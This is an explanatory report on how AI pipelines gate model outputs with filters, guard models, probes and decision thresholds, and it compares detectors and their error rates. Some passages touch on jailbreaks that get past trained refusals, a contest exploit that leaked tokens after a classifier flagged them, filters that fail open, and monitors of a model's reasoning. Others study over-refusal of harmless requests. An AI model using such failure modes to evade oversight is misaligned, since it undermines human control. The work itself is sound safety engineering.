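# Gating and switching of model outputs in AI pipelines

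## What a gate does in a language-model pipeline

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that offer such models to the public usually place software between the user and the model. This software receives the request, adds instructions, checks the input and output, and displays the result. Engineers call the model and the surrounding software a pipeline. A gate is a component of the pipeline that passes, stops or diverts an item depending on a score or a rule. The item may be a user's request, a draft answer, or an action the model proposes, such as running a command on a computer. Most gates in chat products are meant to prevent harms such as help with weapons or malicious software, hate speech, or leaks of personal data.

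### One request, from input to release

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant why bleach and ammonia should not be stored together. The assistant runs on Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that gives developers access to language models, and its developer has turned on the service's filters. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service first checks the request against every policy the developer has configured (denied topics, word lists, categories of harmful content), running the checks in parallel to save time. If any check flags the request, the user gets a message the developer wrote beforehand, and AWS charges for the checks but not for the model.

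The bleach question should get through, and the model then generates an answer. The service runs a second check on the answer. If the check finds a problem, the service may replace the whole answer with the prepared message or mask its sensitive parts, depending on the policy. Otherwise, the answer goes to the application unchanged.

Other services follow the same order but report a stop differently. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that Azure OpenAI, the company's cloud service for OpenAI's models, returns an error for a flagged request and an ordinary response for a flagged answer, with a note that the filter cut it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, a stopped request returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". An application that checks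 only for errors will mistake such a refusal for an empty answer.

Many products also stream, showing the answer while the model is still writing it, so the output check has to run during generation. Azure sends each segment as it is completed and stops at the first one the filter catches. By then, the user has already read the earlier segments.

### The parts of a gate

Every gate in this report has the same few parts. The detector turns text, or signals from inside the model, into a score. The threshold is the score above which the gate acts, and a flag marks an item as over the threshold. A path is a route the item can take after the gate: release, refusal, another model, or human review. The part that acts on the flag works like an electrical switch whose position is set by the score. Such a switch can let current flow, stop it, or divert it to another conductor.

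The simplest kind is the hard gate. Write *x* for the request, *f(x)* for the model's answer, *g(x)* for the detector's score, *t* for the threshold and *r* for a fixed refusal message. What the user sees, *y*, is then:

```
y = f(x)   if g(x) < t
y = r      otherwise
```

To check an answer, the detector takes *f(x)* as input instead of *x*, or takes both. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule with labels in place of scores. Its detector is a guard model, a separate language model trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. The guard model labels each request "Safe" or as one of several risks. If the label is "Safe", the main model answers; otherwise, the system substitutes a refusal template. This version still has a threshold inside the guard model, at the point where the label changes from safe to unsafe.

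In commercial products the threshold is often a coarse setting. Microsoft grades content in four categories (violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm) as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and by default filters medium and high severity content in both requests and answers. AWS's content filters instead have a "strength" setting. Higher strength means a lower threshold, so a filter at high strength blocks text even when the detector has only low confidence that something is wrong.

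A gate can fail even when its detector is right. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. One entry appeared to succeed because a deployment mistake let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the detector had flagged the answer. Azure's filter, by contrast, deliberately lets requests complete unfiltered when it is down or too slow, with an error note in the response that developers can check for. Engineers call this failing open. It keeps the service running but leaves it without a gate while the fault lasts.

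### What else a flag can trigger

Refusal is only one of the paths open to a flagged item. Deployed systems and published experiments use several others:

- Masking removes part of the text and releases the rest. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, its filter for sensitive information can replace personal details with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}.
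- Regeneration throws the draft away and has the model write again. Huang and colleagues put the guard model's explanation in front of the original request before the second attempt, so that the label serves as advice. In a faster variant the model starts writing while the guard model is still reading, and a flag interrupts it.
- Fallback hands the request to a different model. When a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the less capable Claude Opus 5 answers it instead, as described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).
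- A system can also alter how the main model behaves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards around the company's GPT-6 Astra model, gives an example in which the assessment concerns the account and not the single message: for users whom OpenAI judges to be higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests.
- A person may decide. Astra runs under a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised behaviour. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may get a request to review the action before the work goes on. Through the programming interface (API) the task just stops.
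- The flag may change nothing that the user can see. In AWS's "detect mode" the gate records what it would have caught and lets everything through, so that developers can look for mistakes before they turn on blocking.

A mistaken flag does much less harm when a harmless question goes to a slightly weaker model, which still answers it, than when the user gets a fixed refusal. The path can also vary with the kind of risk. In Anthropic's default arrangement, the category of the flag determines which model takes over, and the refusal stands for categories with no recommended substitute.

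### Trained refusals and routers

A model can also decline a request without a gate. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and such a refusal is part of the model's own output. In the notation above, it is a value of *f(x)*, with no *g* or *t*. OpenAI lists trained refusals and gates as separate layers of its defence against cyber misuse, with a third layer that works offline, after the conversation, to find and disrupt abuse.

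Users often cannot tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal. In Anthropic's interface both produce the stop reason "refusal", and developers have to check the category field to learn which classifier blocked the request. In a post on Microsoft's support forum, *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) reported setting the violence and self-harm filters to their most permissive level and still getting a polite refusal when the application tried to book medical appointments. Mujtaba thought the filter had blocked the request by mistake, though nobody had confirmed the cause. But Azure's filter normally produces an error or a filter note. The apology looks more like something the model wrote, in which case no filter setting would have helped.

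Routers are harder to separate from gates because they use nearly the same machinery. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a system for sorting business documents in which a cheap model labels the easy majority in milliseconds and passes a page to a large language model only when its own confidence is low. Like a gate, the system compares a score with a threshold to choose between two paths, but its score measures difficulty, so an error wastes money or mislabels a page and does not release anything dangerous. Anthropic's fallback separates the two purposes by sending a request to another model only when a safety classifier decides it should. If the first model is overloaded, the developer gets an error, even if a second model could have handled the request.

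### The four outcomes

A binary detector is right when it flags a harmful item (a true positive) or leaves a legitimate one alone (a true negative). It is wrong when it flags a legitimate item (a false positive) or misses a harmful one (a false negative).

Huang and colleagues tested several guard models on 3,063 harmful and 5,711 harmless requests. The counts below are calculated from the accuracies they report for two of these models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the openly available WildGuard, and are rounded to whole requests.

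| Outcome | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged (true positive) | 2,943 | 2,728 |
| Harmful, missed (false negative) | 120 | 335 |
| Harmless, flagged (false positive) | 2,451 | 476 |
| Harmless, passed (true negative) | 3,260 | 5,235 |

Llama Guard 3 catches more of the harmful requests than WildGuard, but it also flags 43% of the harmless ones. A developer who switched to WildGuard would flag 1,975 fewer harmless requests and let through 215 more harmful ones. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on what those 215 requests could lead to and what the gate does with the 1,975 when it flags them, neither of which accuracy measures. Choosing a threshold involves the same tradeoff.

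The table makes strict gates look better than they would on real traffic. More than a third of the test requests are harmful, whereas Huang and colleagues expect only a very small fraction of requests to be harmful in most applications. In those applications, false positives would far outnumber true positives. The harmless set also includes about 1,700 items that test honesty or tolerance of typing errors and other noise, and a guard model that misclassifies these might do better on ordinary questions.

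### Why developers add gates to trained refusals

Pipelines use gates partly because jailbreaks can defeat a model's trained refusals. Sharma and colleagues tested a Claude model on jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical-weapons information. The model alone refused 14% of them; with one classifier on the input and another on the output, the system refused over 95%. The system with classifiers also refused an extra 0.38 percentage points of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing power to answer. Training has improved since then. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the gain to new training techniques. Astra still fails to refuse about one request in twelve in those tests. The two companies used different attacks in different fields, so their results are not directly comparable.

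A gate is also easier to change than a trained refusal. A trained refusal is stored in the same weights (the numbers set during training) as everything else the model can do, so changing it means training the model further and then checking that nothing else has shifted. A gate is a separate and usually smaller system, so a developer can replace it without retraining the model.

Anthropic changed the classifiers that gate Fable 5 twice in the summer of 2026. It released the model on 9 June, and within days the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. By 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The second change loosened the restrictions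 on biology. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, reasoning that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. In August it rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier, retrained it, and found in its own tests that about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the narrower classifier misses, although Anthropic did check that it still generally fires on harmful material and on dual-use material, which has both legitimate and harmful uses.

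A developer can also leave the gate out. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safety classifiers and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as lacking those classifiers. If Anthropic had relied only on trained refusals, it would have needed two differently trained models.

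This independence has a drawback, which is central to Huang and colleagues' case against hard gates. If a guard model applies a stricter standard than the written policy of the model behind it, the system refuses requests that the policy allows, and the user never sees the main model's answer, however good it would have been. The mismatch can also appear later, even if nobody changes the application. AWS, for example, updates the models behind its filters periodically and automatically, and advises customers to keep testing.

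## How a detector scores a request or an answer

Detectors compute the score *g(x)* in different ways. Some match the characters of the text against a list. Others run the text through a second language model, which either learned its categories of harm in training or is given a written policy each time. A linear probe computes the score from the main model's internal activations rather than from the text.

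### Word lists and patterns

The oldest detectors search the text for entries on a list. An entry may be a word, part of a word, or a regular expression, which is a pattern describing the form of a string (such as four groups of four digits for a card number). The software usually converts the text to lower case before searching, then returns 1 if anything matches and 0 otherwise. Some filters give each entry a weight and use the sum of the matching entries' weights as the score.

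Searching text for listed words or patterns takes very little computation, and a developer can see which entry caused a flag. It works well for targets with a fixed form, such as card numbers and email addresses, but badly when the harm depends on meaning. In 1996 the internet provider AOL's filter stopped people in Scunthorpe, a town in northern England, from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Matching only whole words prevents that mistake, but a filter with "kill" on its list would still block the question "How do I kill mosquitoes?"

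Lists also miss harmful statements made in ordinary words. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that public schools should not admit disabled children. It contains no slur or profanity, so a list has nothing to match.

### Guard models

Developers train a guard model so that the next thing it writes is a verdict. To score a request, the software pastes it into a template along with a description of what counts as harmful. The guard then does what any language model does and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Only two of those tokens matter: "unsafe" and "safe" for Meta's Llama Guard, "Yes" and "No" for Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian, whose templates ask whether the text breaks a rule. Hu gets a score from such a pair by ignoring all other tokens and rescaling the two so that they add up to 1:

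```
s = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))
```

If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.72 and "safe" 0.18, with the other 0.10 spread over the rest of the vocabulary, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. To score an answer, the software usually puts both the request and the answer into the template, which makes the guard an exchange classifier.

Many pipelines never compute a numerical score. Guard models generate a label and do not directly output a probability for each class, as *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out. A developer who reads only the label must accept the guard's built-in threshold, which amounts to 0.5. Setting a different threshold requires the token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces hide.

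Alibaba's Qwen3Guard instead offers a coarse adjustment through a third label for controversial items. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), these items count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The choice of mode matters even for clearly harmful requests. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version on 1,100 requests they had chosen as unambiguously harmful. It caught 94.9% in strict mode and would have caught 82.3% in loose mode, because it had labelled about one in eight of the requests controversial.

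Guard models capture far more meaning than a word list does, but a short phrase can still sway their scores. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) fed requests to several guards a tenth at a time, from left to right. The score often jumped from low to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, although they had expected it to rise gradually. Moving the phrase could reverse the verdict. Many applications also add fetched documents to the prompt, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that these additions flipped the verdict on between 3% and 24% of requests, depending on the guard. Most of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

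Lek and colleagues think the cause is the training target. A guard that has to get only one word right can learn any cue that separates the two classes in its training data. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, turns the question around and measures which label better explains the text:

```
s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)
```

LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and estimates how well it could restore them if the text were unsafe, then does the same assuming the text is safe. If the first estimate is higher, it labels the text unsafe. Since every hidden word contributes to the score, one alarming phrase should affect it less. On harmless prompts that look harmful, LLaDA-Guard was right 88% of the time, compared with 77% for WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI with almost the same average performance on the other tests. LLaDA-Guard needs more computing, because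 with the default settings it makes six reconstructions per item, while an ordinary guard makes one prediction.

### From Llama Guard to its successors

Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023 and has since rebuilt it on newer base models. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a competing guard, reports that Llama Guard 2 uses Llama 3, Llama Guard 3 uses Llama 3.1, and Llama Guard 4 derives from Llama 4 Scout. Other developers fine-tuned Llama Guard to make Aegis Guard, which comes in a defensive and a permissive version, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). Qwen3Guard now offers that choice in a single model.

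Among the early guards, Llama Guard 3 covers 14 hazard categories and ShieldGemma covers four (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment), according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). Some of ShieldGemma's poor results below come from this narrower coverage, since a guard can't be expected to catch what its policy leaves out. In the 2026 comparisons, Qwen3Guard and newer versions of Granite Guardian mostly outperform both families, though WildGuard, from 2024, still does well.

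### How current guards compare

Waibl and colleagues ran 24 detectors on requests and 23 on answers, nearly all of them five times. The request set has 100 harmful items in each of 11 categories, from weapons and cyberattacks to self-harm, plus 300 harmless ones. The answer set drops hate speech and has 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless pairs of request and answer. A selection of the results, in per cent:

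| Detector | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 94.9 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 93.5 | 0.3 | 94.6 | 0.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1 | 0.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| WildGuard | 92.5 | 0.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6 | 20.3 | 93.9 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 0.0 |
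| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4 | 2.0 | 82.3 | 2.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |

The gap between the best guard model and the best general model is within statistical noise. The guard model is faster, taking 0.19 seconds per request compared with 0.72 for the general model.

The very low false-positive rates come from an easy test. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline content, and with only 300 harmless items, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.3%, or 13,000 mistaken flags per million harmless requests. On requests written to look like jailbreaks, Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of the harmful ones but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones, which suggests that it responds more to the jailbreak style than to the content of the request. Test data can also inflate a detector's score in less obvious ways. A small Mistral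 model scored about 97% in an early run, but the team noticed that another Mistral model had written part of the test. After they paraphrased that part, the score fell to 94%.

A guard's rank on one dataset is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Lek and colleagues compared 12 existing guards on six datasets by F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. Four different guards came first on at least one dataset. Llama Guard 3 ranked first on OpenAI's moderation set but tenth on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked first on BeaverTails and eighth on OpenAI's set.

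Even the character of a guard can reverse. Huang and colleagues found Llama Guard 3 strict and WildGuard more lenient. Set beside two other tests, that result looks like a property of their data and setup as much as of the guards:

| Test | Llama Guard 3: harmless flagged | Llama Guard 3: harmful missed | WildGuard: harmless flagged | WildGuard: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 43% | 4% | 8% | 11% |
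| Hu | 5% | 35% | 13% | 11% |
| Lek and colleagues, harmless prompts that look harmful | 5% | not applicable | 23% | not applicable |

Hu drew about 200 items from each of six benchmarks for this comparison, half of them harmful. Nearly a third of the harmless items that Huang and colleagues used came from WildGuard's test set, which probably helped WildGuard. That overlap can't explain why Llama Guard 3 went from missing 4% of harmful items to 35%. The benchmarks define harm differently (one counts offensive remarks in dialogue, while another counts attempts to get past a model's safeguards), and a guard whose policy matches one definition will miss much of what another benchmark counts as harmful.

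Training a guard on the target data helps, but the improvement carries over poorly to data from new sources. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, pooled nine datasets into 32,460 items and relabelled them under one set of categories. Three language models labelled each item, and human annotators settled the 12,327 on which the models disagreed. Before fine-tuning, the best guard classified 77% of items correctly as safe or unsafe. After fine-tuning on part of the data, nearly every guard reached about 88%. The team then repeated the fine-tuning with two sources held back. On familiar sources, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 91 and Llama Guard 3 had 90, but on the held-back sources they scored 37 and 66. Part of the drop occurs because harmful items are rarer in the held-back sources, which lowers F1, and the rest is a failure to generalise.

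A developer choosing a guard therefore needs a sample of the traffic the guard will screen, labelled according to the developer's own policy. Public leaderboards are useful mainly for ruling out weak guards.

### Models that read a policy

A policy-reading classifier receives its definition of harm with each item, whereas an ordinary guard model learns it in training. The developer writes a plain-language policy describing what is forbidden and what is allowed, and the software sends it to the model with the item. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a label. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. It comes in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters, and anyone can download the weights. It has no default policy, so *AprielGuard* had to supply one to test it.

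A policy reader, a model that reads the written policy along with each request, applies an edit to the policy from the next request. A trained classifier, such as Anthropic's for biology, has to be retrained when the rules change. A policy reader therefore suits rules that change often, or rules that only one company has and for which no training data exists.

Reasoning can also change what kind of mistakes a model makes. Hu compared Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, with a version trained to reason before it decides. The original flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones. The reasoning version was far more usable because it flagged only 17% of harmless items, though it missed 21% of harmful ones.

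The score comes from the last step. If the interface provides token probabilities, the software can read them at the final label, as it would with a guard model. If not, the developer can prompt the model to output a confidence rating from 1 to 10, which allows only ten possible scores.

Detectors that read a written policy are slower. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard took 0.51 seconds per request, nearly three times as long as Qwen3Guard, and caught fewer harmful requests. It also returned no verdict on about 9 of 1,400 requests, while the general model gpt-oss-20b returned none on about 276. A pipeline needs a rule for such cases, because treating a missing verdict as "safe" means failing open, or letting requests through unchecked.

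Results also depend on how the developer words the instructions. The evidence comes from general models, so it may overstate the problem for a model trained to follow policies. Waibl and colleagues gave four general models either a very short instruction to label the prompt, a longer one, or the longer one with the test's own list of harm categories. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.9% with the shortest version to 89.8% with the full list, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 74.5% to 84.5%. In one of Hu's checks, which kept the items and the policy the same, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" raised the share of harmless items flagged by a small model called OLMo from 3% to 73%.

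### Linear probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, usually thousands of them, called the hidden state. A linear probe takes one such list and turns it into a probability:

```
p = sigmoid(w·h + b),   where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here *h* is the hidden state, often that of the last token or an average over all tokens. The weights *w* are a list of the same length that gives the importance of each number in *h*. To compute *w·h*, the probe multiplies each number in *h* by its weight and adds up the results. The bias *b* is a single number added to this sum to shift it up or down. The sigmoid function converts the total, *z*, to a value between 0 and 1, with *z* = 0 giving 0.5.

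Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, and training had produced *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. One user asks how to make a toxic gas, and another asks why bleach and ammonia should not be stored together:

```
toxic gas:  h = (1.5, 0.5)   z = 2(1.5) − 0.5 − 1 =  1.5   p = 0.82
storage:    h = (0.5, 1.0)   z = 2(0.5) − 1.0 − 1 = −1.0   p = 0.27
```

With a threshold of 0.5, the gate flags the toxic-gas request and passes the storage question. The points where *p* is exactly 0.5 form the straight line 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ = 1, and the gate flags everything on one side of it. Raising the threshold to 0.9 moves the line without changing its slope, and the gate then passes the toxic-gas request too.

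To find *w* and *b*, developers collect hidden states from labelled examples and adjust the numbers to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

```
loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]
```

The label *y* is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The loss for the toxic-gas request is 0.20 if it is labelled harmful and 1.70 if it is labelled harmless. In the second case, training would adjust *w* and *b* to lower the score.

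The main model has to compute *h* anyway, so a probe adds only a few thousand multiplications, whereas a guard model may have billions of parameters of its own. A probe can also run on each new token while an answer is being written. However, the developer needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial interfaces don't provide, and has to train a new probe whenever the main model changes. Because the probe's boundary is straight, no choice of *w* and *b* will separate harmful items from harmless ones if the harmful items lie on both sides of the harmless ones.

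In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) plotted the hidden states of a model that handles both images and text. Harmful and harmless requests were clearly separated at every layer, so telling them apart is fairly easy. But a probe trained on requests also flags the many harmful ones that the model would have refused or answered with a warning. Li and Zhan trained their classifiers to flag only the cases in which the model's answer was itself harmful. These classifiers are more elaborate than a plain probe. Each one takes a weighted average of the hidden states of all the tokens in the answer, using learned weights, and applies a linear layer to the result. Li and Zhan trained one classifier for each layer of the model, kept the ones that did well on validation data, and let them vote.

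### Does a score of 0.8 mean 80%?

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it turns out to be right. Of all the items that it scores at about 0.8, 80% should be harmful. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, where confidence is *s* for a flagged item and 1 − *s* for one that passes, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct:

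```
ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |share correct − average confidence|
```

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 verdicts. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 and 80% are correct. For the other 400, its average confidence is 0.70 and 65% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Most detectors are too confident. In Hu's tests, the six general models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.205. Guard models did better, ranging from 0.076 for Aegis Guard to 0.178 for ShieldGemma 9B, but those errors are still too large to read a score of 0.8 as an 80% probability. Calibration also gets worse on unfamiliar material. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents another guard, reports that the smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE of about 0.06 on WildGuard's test set, but between 0.39 and 0.50 on three benchmarks of agent behaviour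 and custom policies.

Developers usually correct miscalibrated scores with temperature scaling. They divide *z*, the input to the sigmoid (for a guard model, the logarithm of P(unsafe) / P(safe)), by a constant *T* fitted on labelled examples. Hu found that the best *T* for the general model Gemma 2 9B was about 6.2, which turns a raw score of 0.99 into 0.68. Gemma's raw score has to reach about 0.9998 to correspond to a probability of 80%. Fitting one constant per model cut the calibration error of the six general models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

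Temperature scaling doesn't make a detector better at telling harmful items from harmless ones, because it doesn't change the order of the scores or move any score across 0.5. A low expected calibration error (ECE) can also make a poor detector look good. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of harmful items.

Conversely, a detector can rank items well but score them on the wrong scale. On one of the datasets that Lek and colleagues used, ShieldGemma 2B had an F1 of only 26 with the threshold at 0.5, but it scored 91 out of 100 on a measure that averages over all possible thresholds. It mostly scored harmful items higher than harmless ones, but it scored too many harmful items below 0.5. Such a guard may need only a lower threshold, but a developer who looked at F1 alone would have rejected it.

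Even a perfectly calibrated score is accurate only for the mix of harmful and harmless items it was calibrated on. Hu's test set is half harmful, and Lek and colleagues assume the same split when they convert their score into a probability. With that split, a calibrated score of 0.8 means that a harmful item is four times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. If only 1 item in 100 is harmful, the odds that an item scored at 0.8 is harmful are 4 to 99, or about a 4% chance.

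## Choosing the score at which a gate closes

A 4% chance that a request is harmful may or may not justify blocking it, depending on how bad the harm would be and how bad a mistaken refusal would be.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that an item is harmful, *H* the cost of releasing a harmful item and *c* the cost of a false positive. Releasing the item has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. The gate should block when releasing is the more expensive choice:

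```
pH > (1 − p)c,   which rearranges to   p > c / (c + H)
```

If releasing harmful output is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive (*H* = 1000, *c* = 1), the threshold is 1/1001, or about 0.1%. The gate then blocks even a request that is 99.8% likely to be legitimate. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule and gives the example that a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine. A threshold of 0.5, which is built into guard models that return only a label, is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

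The threshold depends on how many times worse a harmful answer is than a mistaken refusal. A developer therefore only has to decide how many mistaken refusals are worth accepting to stop one harmful answer, without putting a monetary value on harm.

Both costs are differences between blocking and releasing, and they are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticises a well-known German loan dataset whose cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. A developer makes the same mistake by counting the value of a lost answer twice, as a cost of refusing and as a benefit of releasing. *H* is only the harm that blocking would prevent, so it is small if the user can find the same text in a textbook.

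The rule also needs *p* to be a real probability. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, points out that scores which merely rank items correctly won't do. Even a calibrated score needs adjusting if the test data contained far more harm than the traffic does. Elkan proves a general formula for this adjustment. For a score *s* calibrated on data that is half harmful, and a base rate of *π*, it comes to:

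```
p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)
```

The formula assumes that only the proportions change, so that harmful items in the traffic resemble the harmful items in the test, and likewise for harmless ones. Combining it with the cost rule gives a threshold on the detector's own score:

```
block when   s / (1 − s) > (c / H) × (1 − π) / π
```

With *H* = 1000, *c* = 1 and 1 harmful request in 10,000, the right-hand side is about 10, so the gate should block above *s* = 10/11, or 0.91. This score threshold is equivalent to a threshold of 0.1% on the true probability, so a gate that looks lenient may already be as strict as *H* and *c* justify.

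Developers whose scores aren't probabilities can skip the formula. They try every threshold on labelled examples, weight the mistakes at each by how serious they are, and keep the threshold with the lowest total. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, for Google DeepMind's detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error in which the rate of missed attacks had a weight of 5 and the rate of false positives on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50. Because these weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, a single missed attack counts for more than a single false positive, even though its weight is ten times smaller. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, it counts for about 1,000 times as much.

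### When the alternative is a weaker answer

Fallback changes both sides of the comparison. The user still gets an answer, so *c* is now only the loss from a weaker one, but the second model may still deliver some share *r* of the harm. Switching models has an expected cost of *prH* + (1 − *p*)*c*, so it beats releasing the first model's answer when:

```
p > c / (c + (1 − r)H)
```

Suppose a weaker answer is a tenth as bad for a legitimate user as a refusal (*c* = 0.1), *H* is still 1000, and the second model does a fifth of the harm the first would. The threshold falls to 1 in 8,001, about one-eighth of the threshold for refusing. The gate can divert many more requests than it could refuse because diverting a legitimate request by mistake does the user less harm than refusing it.

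If the second model delivers 95% of the harm, however, the threshold rises to 1 in 501, twice the threshold for refusing. With these figures, fallback justifies a stricter gate than refusal only if *r* is below 0.9. Because *r* depends on what the weaker model can do in each field, one value won't suit every category of request.

A system can also use both fallback and refusal. Refusing becomes better than falling back once the harm that gets through the weaker model outweighs the extra loss from refusing. With *r* = 0.2, this threshold is *p* = 0.9 / (0.9 + 200), or about 0.45%. The gate would release requests with *p* below 0.0125%, send those between 0.0125% and 0.45% to the weaker model, and refuse the rest.

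### Paying for a review

Now suppose a person can examine an item at cost *k* and always decides correctly. Review is cheaper than releasing when *k* < *pH*, and cheaper than blocking when *k* < (1 − *p*)*c*. It therefore pays when:

```
k/H < p < 1 − k/c
```

With *H* = 1000, *c* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, review pays between 0.05% and 50%. The expected costs at four points show how the choice changes:

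| Probability of harm | Release | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Release |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.50 | Review |
| 10% | 100 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Review |
| 80% | 800 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Block |

Review is never worthwhile if its burden is as great as the harm of a false positive, because refusing every doubtful case would then be the smaller loss. A mistaken refusal in casual chat probably matters less than a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Review makes more sense where a mistaken stop does serious harm, such as suspending a company's account. The same comparison applies when an AI agent must choose between acting and asking first.

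The third option is an old idea in pattern recognition. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) credits the cost-based model to Chow's 1970 paper. Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains when the expected cost of its best guess exceeds the cost of abstaining, *k*. If both kinds of error cost 1, it abstains for *p* between *k* and 1 − *k*, so it abstains only if *k* is below 0.5. The range in the example above is wide and lopsided because one error costs 1,000 times as much as the other.

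Later work on selective prediction, in which a classifier decides only some of its cases, often sets no penalty for abstaining. One version, which Franc and colleagues trace to Pietraszek (2005), fixes an acceptable error rate for the cases the classifier decides and lets it decide as many as possible. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed how to find a threshold that does this for an already trained classifier. Franc and colleagues add the reverse version, which fixes the share of cases to decide and minimises the errors among them. They prove that all these formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, a cutoff on the expected loss from deciding, with a random choice for cases exactly at the cutoff.

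Fixing the share suits a moderation team that can handle, say, 500 cases a day. The team should review the cases where the best automatic decision has the highest expected loss. With *H* = 1000 and *c* = 1, that loss peaks at the break-even probability of 0.1%, so reviewers should start with requests near the threshold. They should leave the most suspicious ones to the gate, which can block them with little risk of a mistake.

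This analysis assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer misses 1 harmful item in 100, a review costs 0.5 + 10*p*, and the range in which review is worthwhile ends at 4.5% instead of 50%. If the reviewer wrongly rejects half the legitimate items, review is not worthwhile at any value of *p*, because blocking without review costs no more.

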